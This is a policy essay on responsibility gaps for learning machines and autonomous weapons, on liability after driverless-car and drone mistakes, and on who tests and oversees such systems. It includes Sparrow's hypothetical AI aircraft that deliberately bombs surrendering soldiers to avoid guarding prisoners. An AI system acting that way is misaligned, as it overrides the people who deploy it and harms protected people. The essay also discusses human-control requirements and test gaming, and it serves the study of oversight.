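A responsibility gap is a harm for which it would be unfair to hold any person responsible, because a machine made the choice. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, gave the problem its name. The argument has four steps:

1. It is fair to hold someone responsible for an outcome only if she had enough control over it. She must have known the relevant facts and been able to choose differently.
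2. With an ordinary machine, somebody has that control. The operator has it as long as the machine works as the manual describes, and the manufacturer answers for any departure from the manual.
3. A machine that keeps learning in use changes the rules it acts on, so neither the operator nor the manufacturer can predict what it will do in a particular case.
4. Nobody therefore has enough control over some of the things such a machine does, and it would be unfair to hold anyone responsible for them.

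In one of Matthias's examples, a lift that learns from traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and a business deal suffers. The manufacturer never programmed that behaviour and could not have foreseen it. Matthias thinks that people won't give up such machines, because simpler ones can't do the same work, and that society therefore has to deal with the gap in responsibility.

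In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) uses the problem to argue against autonomous weapons. In his example, an aircraft run by an advanced AI deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms, perhaps because it calculates that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. Sparrow holds that a war can be just only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it, because enemies and their families are owed at least that much respect.

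Sparrow then rules out each candidate. The programmers may have warned that the aircraft could attack the wrong people, and a machine that learns from experience will make choices they did not predict. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown children do. The commander ordered the launch, but that order did not determine whom the aircraft attacked. Punishing the aircraft makes no sense unless it can suffer. Sparrow compares such machines to child soldiers, who are too young to answer for decisions that their commanders don't control. Using the weapon would therefore wrong its victims if nobody is blamed, or wrong the officer who is blamed.

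This argument does not cover any weapon now in service. Sparrow accepts that existing autonomous weapons are like long-range artillery, where the commander takes on the risk of a stray shell when she orders fire. The same comparison applies to the quadcopters that Ukraine reportedly sent to Bakhmut, which attacked whatever matched a pattern and had no reasons of their own for doing so. The responsibility gap Sparrow describes would arise only with a machine far more independent than the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon requires.

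### Answering for the decision to deploy

The third step of Matthias's argument is the weakest. A company that can't predict a particular error may still know roughly how often errors happen. Matthias argues that such statistics don't rule out errors and so don't help decide who is responsible. But a taxi company that expects one serious injury for every 90 million miles, and runs its cars for 270 million, has knowingly accepted about three. Even if the company can't predict who will be hurt, people can fairly ask it whether the service was worth the risk and whether it could have made the cars safer. Many machines also don't learn while in use. Their makers test and release each new version, so somebody approved the version that did the harm.

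Wood (2026) makes a similar reply for weapons. Before launch, an officer can choose where and when a weapon operates, how far it flies, what it carries and which sensor readings must agree before it attacks. Suppose an anti-tank weapon can tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers. An officer who knows this can keep it away from building sites, or send it only at night, when builders are at home. Wood argues that if it still hits a bulldozer, the officer was in control of the weapon in the same sense as a soldier who throws a grenade into a building that enemies are firing from, knowing that civilians might be inside. Wood (2024) concludes that some person is almost always responsible for the decision to deploy and for what follows.

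Wood assumes that the officer is competent and acts in good faith, and that the weapon doesn't learn in the field. Even then, the argument shows only that somebody must justify the launch. If the officer took every sensible precaution and the bulldozer's driver was unlucky, she owes his family an explanation, but it would be harsh to call her guilty of his death. If a just war requires a guilty person for every wrongful death, autonomous weapons fail Sparrow's test, as does artillery. But careful use of today's autonomous weapons can pass if a just war requires only someone who can answer for taking the risk.

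Wood is more worried about decision-support software, because people who defer to its recommendations are still formally in charge but no longer make the decisions themselves. The reports about the school at Minab support this concern. An officer who launches a drone at least has to think about what it might hit, but staff approving a long list of targets can each assume someone else has checked them.

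Another reply is that a firm or state can be responsible even if no individual is. *Resolving responsibility gaps for lethal autonomous weapon systems* (2022) argues for a collective, political form of responsibility when military AI fails. Similarly, the law has long made employers pay for their employees' negligence, and it can make manufacturers pay for a defective product without proof that a particular engineer was careless. Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, which makes the gap look larger than it is. A company can pay, disclose its records and change its product even though it can't feel guilt.

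### Tracking and tracing

Many critics of autonomous weapons ask for meaningful human control, partly so that somebody remains responsible for what the weapons do. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) tries to turn this slogan into requirements that engineers can design for, and proposes two necessary conditions.

The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the facts that bear on those reasons, so that its behaviour would change if they did. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate a failure with image-recognition software that seemed able to tell wolves from huskies but was actually detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf photographs. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. A weapon that recognised enemy lorries by the muddy tracks they usually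 drive on would have the same fault. It could pass every test and still mistake a school bus on the same road for an enemy lorry.

The tracing condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system both understands what it can do and accepts that others may rightly hold her to account for its effects. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits but think its use is the army's business, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon because nobody trained them properly. Each group meets only half of the condition, so there is a responsibility gap even though everyone means well.

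In the 2003 Patriot case, authority over the weapon and awareness of its risks lay largely with different people. The officer who ordered the launchers to ready had authority over them but overlooked what the order would do. Hawley had long warned about the automatic mode but did not command the batteries.

The conditions do not require anyone to watch each attack. People can also meet the tracking condition by simplifying the surroundings, for example by giving driverless cars lanes separate from cyclists. Control doesn't guarantee good behaviour. A commander who uses a weapon because it can't comply with the laws of war is in control of it and is plainly guilty.

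Wood objects that the tracking condition is too demanding. A thermostat is under its owner's control, yet it will keep cooling the room when a visiting colleague is sick and needs warmth. Part of this objection fails, because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require a system to follow only the reasons relevant to its task, and to do so reliably enough for its purpose. But they also say that autonomous weapons fail the condition because they can't follow the reasoning that international law requires, and Wood is right that no law requires a weapon to reason. The officer has to do that before launch. The tracing condition is more useful in practice, because an inspector can check it by asking who understood the system's limits and who had accepted responsibility for it.

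### Why the nearest person gets the blame

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that people often blame the nearest human operator for an accident, even if she had little control. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, Elish argues, the operator absorbs the blame and so protects the reputation of the machine and of the organisation behind it. Accidents therefore suggest a different problem from the one that worries philosophers, which is that nobody will take the blame.

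At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor, and part of its core melted. Within two weeks, a front-page headline in the Los Angeles Times blamed human error. But the control room had no gauge that directly showed the level of cooling water in a crucial tank, and managers had ignored a recurring blockage and skimped on testing valves. After Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people, American news reports concentrated on the pilots' confusion. But ice had blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, and the autopilot had switched off. Airbus knew about the sensor problem and had begun replacing the sensors, but not yet on that aircraft.

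Elish also describes an exception. In the 1980s, software faults in the Therac-25, a radiation-therapy machine, caused massive overdoses in at least six patients, and the press blamed the computer. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, and by then investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. This suggests that operators are most at risk of blame in the first days after a disaster, when their actions are visible but the software's are not.

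These are a few well-chosen cases, mostly seen through the American press, so they can't show how often people blame the wrong person. Elish is also writing about public perceptions, not legal liability. The operators in these cases did make serious mistakes, but it is unfair to stop the inquiry there.

### A driverless car kills a pedestrian

If a driverless taxi kills a pedestrian in the United States, the victim's family could sue the company for negligence. They would have to prove that the company failed to take reasonable care, for example by ignoring test results, and that this failure caused the death. The evidence would be in the company's records, and the family would need expensive experts to understand it.

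They could also bring a product-liability claim, which concerns the car rather than the company's conduct. In most states they would still need to show that a safer design was feasible. This can be hard when the software causes fewer crashes than people do, because a change that would have saved this woman might have made the car less safe in other situations. A company that builds taxis for its own use may also argue that product-liability law doesn't apply because it sold rides rather than cars.

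In the closest real case, a test car running Uber's software killed Elaine Herzberg on 18 March 2018 as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was at the wheel but looking at her phone. Federal investigators found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash. The software kept changing its classification of her, never recognised her as a pedestrian, and made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had set the car's original automatic braking to switch off when Uber's software was driving, and had recently cut the staff in each test car from two people to one.

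Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that the company was not criminally liable. They charged Vasquez, the operator, with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment and received three years' probation. She was the only person convicted. The investigators' final report named her inattention as the probable cause but also criticised Uber's safety procedures and its supervision of drivers. Vasquez deserved some of the blame, since watching the road was her job, but Uber had assigned her alone to a long, uneventful watch, a task people are known to do badly.

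Juries can assign each party a share of the responsibility. In 2019, George McGee bent down to look for a dropped phone while his Tesla was on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system. The car went through a junction in Florida at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked car and the couple standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), a jury found Tesla 33% responsible in August 2025. It awarded $42.6 million in compensation from the company and $200 million in punitive damages, and a judge upheld the verdict in February 2026. Punitive damages made up more than four-fifths of the total, even though the jury thought someone else was mainly at fault.

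Tesla appealed the verdict, and the appeal was pending in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026). The Chamber, a business group that supports Tesla, argues that the verdict would force carmakers to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry. If the award survives, it will show that a warning to keep watching the road does not always shift all responsibility to the driver.

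Tesla has settled other cases before a jury could hear them. One concerned a pedestrian who died in Arizona in 2023 (Chen, 2026, *Tesla settles lawsuit over fatal pedestrian crash involving Full Self-Driving*). Another concerned a man whose Tesla hit a parked fire engine in California at about 70 miles an hour. The judge in that case had allowed a claim that the name "Autopilot" and Elon Musk's statements misled buyers, according to the Chinese news report *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (IT之家, 2026).

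Confidential settlements pay families sooner and spare them a trial. They also keep the company's engineers off the witness stand, so other drivers learn less about what went wrong. A regulator can sometimes make up for this. The Arizona crash, for example, led to a defect investigation, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Deadly Crash Involving Full Self-Driving* (2026).

### How Britain and the EU simplify the claim

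British law separates payment from blame more clearly. Under a 2018 Act, if an insured automated car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim directly and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. The victim doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless or that the software was defective.

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a company, called the authorised self-driving entity, to take responsibility for how a self-driving car drives. While the car is driving itself, the person in the driving seat can't be prosecuted for the way it drives, though she must take over when the car issues a proper request. If there is nobody to take over, a licensed operator must oversee the journey. Companies and responsible managers commit a crime if they give regulators false safety information or withhold safety information from them, and the penalties are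 heavier if someone dies as a result. The Act also provides for inspectors who investigate crashes to prevent future ones, not to assign blame. The government has been bringing the Act into force in stages and plans to have the full system in place in 2027.

This is a good answer to the problem Elish describes, because the law identifies the responsible company before anyone is hurt. However, if the company disclosed everything, tested carefully and met the required standard, the family may get money and an explanation but see nobody punished. That seems right, since nobody has done anything that deserves punishment.

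The EU's new Product Liability Directive still bases liability on defects but makes them easier to prove. It applies to products that go on sale or into service after 9 December 2026, and treats software, including AI, as a product. A company that makes products for its own use counts as a manufacturer, so a taxi firm that builds its own cars can be liable for their defects even if it sells only rides. Manufacturers are also liable for defects that arise from later updates, or from a system's ability to learn, while the product remains under their control. The manufacturer of Matthias's lift would therefore still be responsible for it, at least for the kinds of harm the directive covers, which do not include an executive's lost business deal.

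The biggest change concerns evidence. Once a family has shown that its claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose what it knows. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. A court can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the family shows that its account is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions. It can usually also escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, which is a useful defence for makers of novel AI.

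### An autonomous drone kills civilians

Suppose an army sends a drone to destroy fuel lorries along a road. The drone's software mistakes a bus for a lorry, and eight civilians die. The officer who launched the drone followed the manual, and tests had shown that the software rarely made this kind of mistake.

She has almost certainly not committed a war crime. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, the relevant crimes are intentionally attacking civilians and launching an attack knowing that it will do clearly excessive harm to civilians. She did neither. Some earlier judgments accepted recklessness, where the attacker knew of a serious risk and went ahead anyway. That could cover an officer who sends a drone into a crowded market knowing that it can't tell shoppers from soldiers, but not one who reasonably trusted good test results. A court martial can convict an officer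 of negligence or of disobeying orders, but she was not careless and she obeyed her orders.

IEET's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* notes that the law has long had doctrines for people who direct the actions of others. The obvious one here is command responsibility, which makes a commander guilty if she knew, or should have known, that her forces were committing crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. It doesn't fit a drone well because it requires a subordinate to commit a crime, and a drone can't do that without being able to intend anything. The doctrine would apply if human subordinates had used the drone criminally and their commander had ignored it.

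Even when people make a deadly mistake themselves, often no one is held fully responsible. In October 2015, the crew of an American gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, mistaking it for a Taliban-held building, and killed at least 42 people. The US military disciplined 16 of its members but charged nobody with a crime, and the general who announced the findings said the term "war crime" was for intentional acts. Autonomy makes this problem worse mainly by removing the crew, whom the military could at least investigate and discipline.

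The state is easier to hold responsible than the officer. International law attributes the acts of armed forces to their state, and a state that breaks the laws of war owes compensation even if no one meant to break them. But an honest mistake may be lawful if the army first took all feasible precautions, as those laws require, and the bus passengers' families might then have no claim. Even if they have one, they generally depend on their own government to take it up, because the International Court of Justice held in 2012 that a state is immune from suits in another country's courts, even over grave violations in war.

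### What American courts will hear

If the drone was American, the families would probably lose in US courts before a judge considered what went wrong. The Federal Tort Claims Act, which lets people sue the government for its employees' negligence, excludes claims arising from wartime combat or in a foreign country. Judges also decline to review some military decisions because they regard them as political questions. A suit against the soldiers normally becomes a suit against the government and then fails for the same reasons.

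The company that built the drone has its own defence. Under *Boyle v. United Technologies*, a 1988 Supreme Court case about a helicopter's escape hatch, a contractor isn't liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned the government of dangers it knew about. This defence may be less secure for AI than for helicopters. An official can approve a drawing of an escape hatch, but no drawing shows how software trained on examples distinguishes a bus from a lorry. If the government approved only a target for accuracy, a court might decide that the company made the important design choices itself.

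The legal claims over the airliner that the Vincennes shot down in 1988 show how these rules work together. Relatives of the victims sued the US government and the companies that had built the ship's Aegis system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court rejected the claims against both because the deaths arose from combat. Iran had meanwhile taken its own case to the International Court of Justice. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the 248 Iranian victims, about $250,000 per victim, without accepting legal liability. The families were paid because Iran had pressed the case for years, and many victims of war have no government that will do this for them.

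Armed forces can also make voluntary payments. After Kunduz, the United States offered $6,000 for each person killed. The Florida jury awarded Benavides's estate $19.5 million from Tesla, not counting punitive damages. Most of the difference comes from whether the family can take the responsible organisation to court, although American juries are also unusually generous and Afghan incomes are low.

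| What the family may be owed | After a driverless car's mistake | After an autonomous drone's mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Someone to blame | A safety driver, if there is one, or managers who hid a danger; otherwise often nobody | Somebody who intended the harm, was seriously careless or broke orders; otherwise nobody |
| Someone to pay | Usually the company or its insurer | The state, if it broke the laws of war and a court or government can make it pay; otherwise only by choice |
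| Someone obliged to explain | Outside investigators, and the company in court if it doesn't settle | Mainly the armed forces, which investigate themselves and can keep the findings secret |

The gap in blame is similar for the military and civilian systems, and it is not always unjust. The military system provides much less compensation and explanation, but the drone's autonomy isn't the cause of either problem. Both come from rules that states made long before they had such drones, and states could change those rules.

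### Paying without proof of intent

In *War Torts* (2016), the American law professor Rebecca Crootof proposed that states pay for serious violations of the laws of war by their autonomous weapons, with no need to prove that any person acted intentionally or recklessly. Courts could still prosecute individuals who did. Her proposal addresses a gap in international law, which has war crimes but no proper equivalent of torts. Criminal law punishes people for wrongs they intended, while tort law makes people and companies pay even for harm they did not intend.

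This puts the cost on the organisation that chose the weapon, set its limits and can afford to pay. It would also avoid Sparrow's dilemma, because someone would answer to the victims and the army would not need to blame an officer who did nothing wrong. But the 2016 proposal covers only unlawful harm, which leaves out many of the cases that make autonomy troubling. If the drone's attack on the bus was a reasonable mistake, a state could argue that it broke no law and owes nothing. In a 2022 article, also called *War Torts*, Crootof proposed that states pay for civilian harm from lawful attacks as well. That version deals with the problem better, but it would be harder to get states to accept because it would cost them more.

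A rule that applied only to autonomous weapons would be a mistake. An army could avoid it by having somebody click "approve" before each strike. The rule would also make an army pay for a drone's errors but not for the more frequent errors of a human crew, which would discourage the army from using the drone even where it would kill fewer civilians. The families on the bus suffer the same loss whether a person or a machine chose the target. The 2022 proposal avoids these problems by covering all weapons.

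The main obstacle is that states would have to agree to be sued, and the ones that use force most often have the most to lose. An international register set up in 2023 is a partial precedent. Since April 2024 it has accepted claims for damage from Russia's invasion of Ukraine. A relative of someone killed at the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia doesn't need to prove whether a pilot or a program directed the drone. But the register only records claims, and it exists because many governments regard the whole invasion as illegal. They are unlikely to set up a similar register for their own wars.

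A government might also prefer to pay and keep its records closed, as carmakers do when they settle, and the same fault could then kill more people. A claims body would need the power to demand a drone's logs, its test results and the limits its operators set. It could borrow the EU's rule on evidence, so that a state that refuses to produce these records, or never kept them, has to pay as if they had proved the claim.

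## Who inspects autonomous systems before and after they are put to use?

A claims body could demand a drone's test results only if someone had tested the drone and kept the results. Inspectors can examine an autonomous system at four points: when an organisation seeks approval for it, during testing, after a failure, and when someone must decide whether to withdraw it. The table shows who carries out these inspections in the United States.

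| | Autonomous weapon | Airliner | Driverless car | Diagnostic software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves it | Senior Pentagon officials | The FAA | No federal agency, though some states issue permits | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) |
| Who tests it | The armed service, with the Pentagon's test office overseeing larger programmes | The manufacturer, under FAA supervision | The company | The manufacturer |
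| Who must hear of failures | The chain of command | The FAA and independent investigators | The federal road-safety regulator | The FDA |
| Who can withdraw it | The Pentagon | The FAA, and foreign regulators in their own airspace | The road-safety regulator and some states | The FDA |

Makers and owners do most of the testing for every system in the table. An outside agency also reviews the test results for the airliner and the diagnostic software, receives reports of failures, and can stop their use. Driverless cars get an intermediate level of outside oversight, because no federal agency checks how well the software drives before a company uses it on public roads.

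### Legal reviews of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Government lawyers ask whether soldiers can aim the weapon at a military target, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether any treaty bans it. More than 170 states have joined the treaty, but only a minority are known to have a regular review procedure. The United States has not joined but has reviewed its weapons under its own policy since the 1970s.

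This works well for a new bullet, whose effects on the body are much the same everywhere. Whether an autonomous weapon is lawful depends far more on where soldiers use it. The anti-tank weapon in Wood's example, which can't tell tanks from bulldozers, might be lawful in an empty desert and unlawful in a city full of building sites. Lawyers can therefore approve an autonomous weapon only together with its operating limits. They need test data to know what those limits should be, and a software update can make their approval out of date.

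Under Article 36, a government that wants a weapon decides by itself whether the weapon is lawful. The article doesn't create an inspectorate or require states to publish their reviews.

### The Pentagon's senior review

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 requires a legal review of autonomous weapons and, for most of them, a policy review as well. Three officials must approve the weapon before formal development begins, and three must approve it before troops receive it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions. The head of research joins them for the first and the head of acquisition for the second.

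Before development, the officials check that the design will let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. This American standard doesn't require a person to approve each attack. The weapon must also stay within the time and area its operators intended, and break off or ask for instructions if it can't. Before fielding, they look for proof that, among other things, the weapon has been tested realistically, its operators are trained, the procedures for switching functions off are clear, and there is a way to notice later changes in how and where troops use it.

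An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets, or the enemy's likely countermeasures, change substantially. Such a rule should catch changes like Boeing's decision to make MCAS stronger. However, the armed service that owns the weapon is the first to judge whether a change is substantial. A working group can advise on whether a weapon needs a review, but only when asked.

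Besides guns that defend ships and bases, the directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons, as long as the department doesn't intend to use them in an autonomous mode. It also exempts supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles against objects such as missiles, and devices, such as jammers, that use non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment. The directive doesn't apply to cyber weapons or mines at all. Officials must document each exemption, and commanders need approval to use an exempt weapon in other ways, such as taking an automatic gun from a base's defences and sending it on an attack.

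In cases of "urgent military need", the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review. The separate requirements for testing and legal review still apply, so an emergency does not justify sending an untested weapon to the front. If it is enforced, this limit is a better safeguard than critics of the waiver might expect.

CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* describes the senior review as "incredibly rigorous". That fairly describes the written procedure, but outsiders can't tell how rigorously officials apply it. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone through the process. Congress has since required annual reports to its defence committees, through 2029, on approvals and deployments.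 The public still has no count of the weapons that officials have approved, rejected or exempted by waiver, so it can't tell whether the review has ever stopped a bad one.

### The missing update

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. The Pentagon does not appear to have published an update by early December, so the 2023 version is still the latest public text, and nobody outside the government can say what a new one would change. A 2023 law requires the Pentagon to tell the defence committees about any change to the directive within 30 days, so they may know of a revision that the public hasn't seen.

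A late update may be better than a rushed one. In June, Senator Gallego, a Democrat, asked the Pentagon whether 90 days was enough time to analyse the danger to American troops from friendly fire (Gallego, 2026). CSIS notes that the annual reviews that follow will put the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time, which makes sense for software that changes this quickly. The reviews would do more good if the Pentagon published what it had learned from the previous year's failures along with the new rules.

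The memorandum's own requirements give some idea of what the update should contain. Under the heading of assurance, it orders agencies to make their AI reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and to test it. Robustness is a demanding standard because it includes maintaining performance outside the intended operating conditions. The memorandum sets a weaker standard for controllability, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and "take corrective action as needed". A commander who studies last week's strikes and then changes the settings could meet that definition, even if nobody could have stopped any of them.

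The memorandum's accountability provisions make commanders and agency heads answerable for preventing censorship, ideological bias, unlawful surveillance and privacy violations. They don't mention attacks on the wrong target, though military law still applies to those. CFR, an American think tank, points out that the memorandum places accountability for AI within the chain of command rather than with outside regulators. This keeps it clear who gives the orders, but it also means that the people who chose a system judge how well it works.

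The Pentagon is setting up a headquarters to speed up the use of drones and other uncrewed systems. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the headquarters should begin operating by 1 October 2027 and that officials are seeking acquisition powers for it. If Congress doesn't pass the necessary legislation, the defense secretary can delegate powers the department already has. The directive applies throughout the department, and its testing rules cover every method of buying weapons, so the new headquarters would have to follow them. That could change if the Pentagon rewrites the directive.

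### What the Senate committee proposed

ARI (2026), a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, objected in a June letter to Congress that the directive leaves "human judgment" undefined and that the Pentagon can rewrite the directive at any time without a vote. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the annual defence bill, finished on 10 June, would partly meet this objection by writing the directive's review process into law.

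According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would require that:

- operators can supervise a system and intervene or end its attack
- a fail-safe allows people to take manual control
- the system gives its controllers enough data to monitor it
- it keeps records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets
- the Pentagon keeps a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

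The draft would also prohibit the use of autonomy or AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. A separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would have prohibited using AI to choose nuclear targets, but the draft would not. Like the promises of nuclear-armed states, it therefore restricts AI more tightly in the final decision than in the advice leading up to it.

The committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons, and its Republican majority accepted text based largely on a Democratic bill. But if officials apply the supervision requirement strictly, it could greatly affect drones that have to fly through jamming. A drone that gives up its attack whenever it loses its radio link might satisfy the rule, but jamming would then defeat it. If the rule only requires that operators be able to intervene while the link works, it won't help the people near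 the target once the enemy starts jamming. Congress would need to choose between these readings or leave the choice to the Pentagon.

Keeping records is also harder for a drone that destroys itself. It would have to send its records before impact, which jamming may prevent, or carry them in a device that survives the explosion. Requiring it to transmit records until the link fails would at least preserve those from the early part of the attack.

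The exemption for systems that are not weapons covers most targeting software. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Clark, an analyst at the Hudson Institute think tank, says the proposals in Congress would bring some oversight to the software that planned strikes in Iran. The reports about the school at Minab make that oversight at least as urgent as new rules for drones.

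The committee's rules are not yet law. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reported that by mid-October the bill had passed the full House but only the committee in the Senate. Both chambers released new versions on 8 December, and *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (Aviation Week, 2026) reported that they still differed. Until Congress passes a final text, the Pentagon can follow, change or ignore the committee's safeguards.

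### A smaller test office

The committee would rely on the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office checks whether weapons work under realistic conditions. The director reports to both Congress and the defense secretary. But the Arms Control Association notes that the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

The cut would affect two of the directive's safeguards. The office approves test plans for the largest programmes, and it decides what data the armed services must collect after a weapon's first operational tests. With fewer staff, it will probably examine fewer plans and ask for less data.

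Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had already ordered the office to cut its staff by about half in 2025, saying it duplicated work done elsewhere. The armed services have their own testers, who would carry on. But those testers work for the organisation that wants the weapon, so an independent check on their findings is especially useful.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, recently examined how closely military AI projects follow the Pentagon's guidelines. GAO surveyed officials from ten of the department's more than 300 AI projects, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Six said their teams had identified risks in operational use. Four said their projects' requirements did not match the guidelines, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the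 system after deployment. The division that teaches staff about the guidelines had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February.

Ten projects are too few to represent 300, and some were at an early stage. The guidelines come from a 2021 memo and aren't binding. Still, if a project official doesn't know whether anyone will monitor the system, there is little reason to assume that anyone will. The Pentagon accepted the GAO's recommendations to clarify responsibilities and deal with the staff shortage, but had not carried them out by 22 October.

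### How civilian systems win approval

The FAA requires an aircraft manufacturer to show that any failure likely to destroy the aircraft is extremely improbable, which usually means a chance of less than one in a billion per flight hour. No single fault may cause such a failure. The manufacturer does most of the tests, and the FAA authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to approve parts of the work on its behalf.

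The weakness of this arrangement is that outside inspectors can judge only what the company shows them. The FAA officials who decided what pilots needed to learn about the 737 MAX did not know that Boeing had extended MCAS, the plane's automated flight-control software, to operate at low speeds. In 2020 Congress tightened the rules on what manufacturers must disclose and on the company employees who act for the FAA.

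The FDA requires the most evidence for high-risk devices and for some new kinds of device, such as software that looks for diabetic eye disease. It has authorised more than 1,000 devices that use AI, but most makers only had to show that their device was substantially equivalent to one already on sale, often without a new clinical trial. Makers can also agree with the FDA in advance which updates they may release and how they will test them. Armed forces could do the same, since an agreed plan for updates would be quicker than a new senior review and safer than no review.

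Carmakers in the United States certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards, and none of those standards measures how well software drives. California partly makes up for this by requiring permits for driverless cars. Elsewhere, the main check on an unsafe system may come only after it has hurt someone.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies more broadly, to "high-risk" systems, including many that assess benefit claims or score people for loans. Developers must build these systems so that a person can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, overrule their results and stop them. The requirement was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed it to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems like these, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products, such as lifts.

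Developers of most stand-alone systems will check their own compliance. Article 14 also sets no minimum share of errors an overseer must catch, so an agency could meet the design requirements without producing the evidence Green wanted. It would be better to require a trial with planted errors before the system goes into use.

The EU's AI Act excludes systems that organisations use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A European army that scored people as suspected militants would therefore not be bound by the human oversight requirements that the Act will impose on a bank that scores loan applicants. The exclusion follows from the EU's limited powers over national security, not from any finding that military systems are safer.

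### What a clean test record proves

Suppose a weapon attacks the wrong target in a share p of its uses. If each trial is independent of the others, the chance of n trials without a mistake is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the failure rate at which a clean record would still occur one time in 20:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 300 clean trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. An army that launched 10,000 of these weapons could still hit the wrong target about 100 times. One mistake in the 300 trials would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

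No aircraft maker could meet the one-in-a-billion standard through test flights alone, because it would need three billion hours without a failure, or about 340 years of continuous flying by 1,000 aircraft. Engineers instead estimate how often each part fails, add independent backups and calculate how likely a part and its backups are to fail together. This is much harder for software that has learned to recognise tanks from photographs, because nobody can divide it into parts with known failure rates. Evidence that a weapon using such software is safe has to come mainly from trials, or from limits on what the weapon can do when the software is wrong.

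The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. If testers fire 30 shots on each of ten days, and whether the software works depends on the weather, the test is closer to ten trials than 300. The upper bound on the failure rate after ten trials without a failure is about 26% (the 3/n shortcut gives too high a figure for so few trials). Three hundred shots at the same plywood tank on the same range may provide even less evidence.

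Weapons seldom get enough real use to make up for this. Taken alone, Patriot's nine successes against Iraqi missiles in 2003 would show only that its failure rate against such missiles was below about 28%.

### Enemies and secrets

The 3/n rule holds only if conditions in the field resemble those in the trials, and an enemy will look for conditions that the testers didn't try. The directive therefore calls for tests against adversaries who adapt. A separate team, free to invent decoys and rewarded for fooling the weapon, would make these tests more realistic, though its failure would show only that the tricks it tried don't work.

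When an enemy learns to fool a weapon, the weapon needs new software quickly. The directive requires proof that engineers can reprogram an AI weapon rapidly, but it also requires tests after each change, and the two requirements are hard to meet together. A unit that updates its drones every week can't run 300 realistic trials each time, and the earlier clean record applies to software the unit no longer uses.

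Units can reduce the problem by repeating a fixed set of safety trials after every update, including trials in which the drone must ignore ambulances, buses and surrendering soldiers. They should keep some of these trials secret from the engineers, who might otherwise tune the software to pass them. If there is no time even for these trials, it would be safer to have an operator select each target again.

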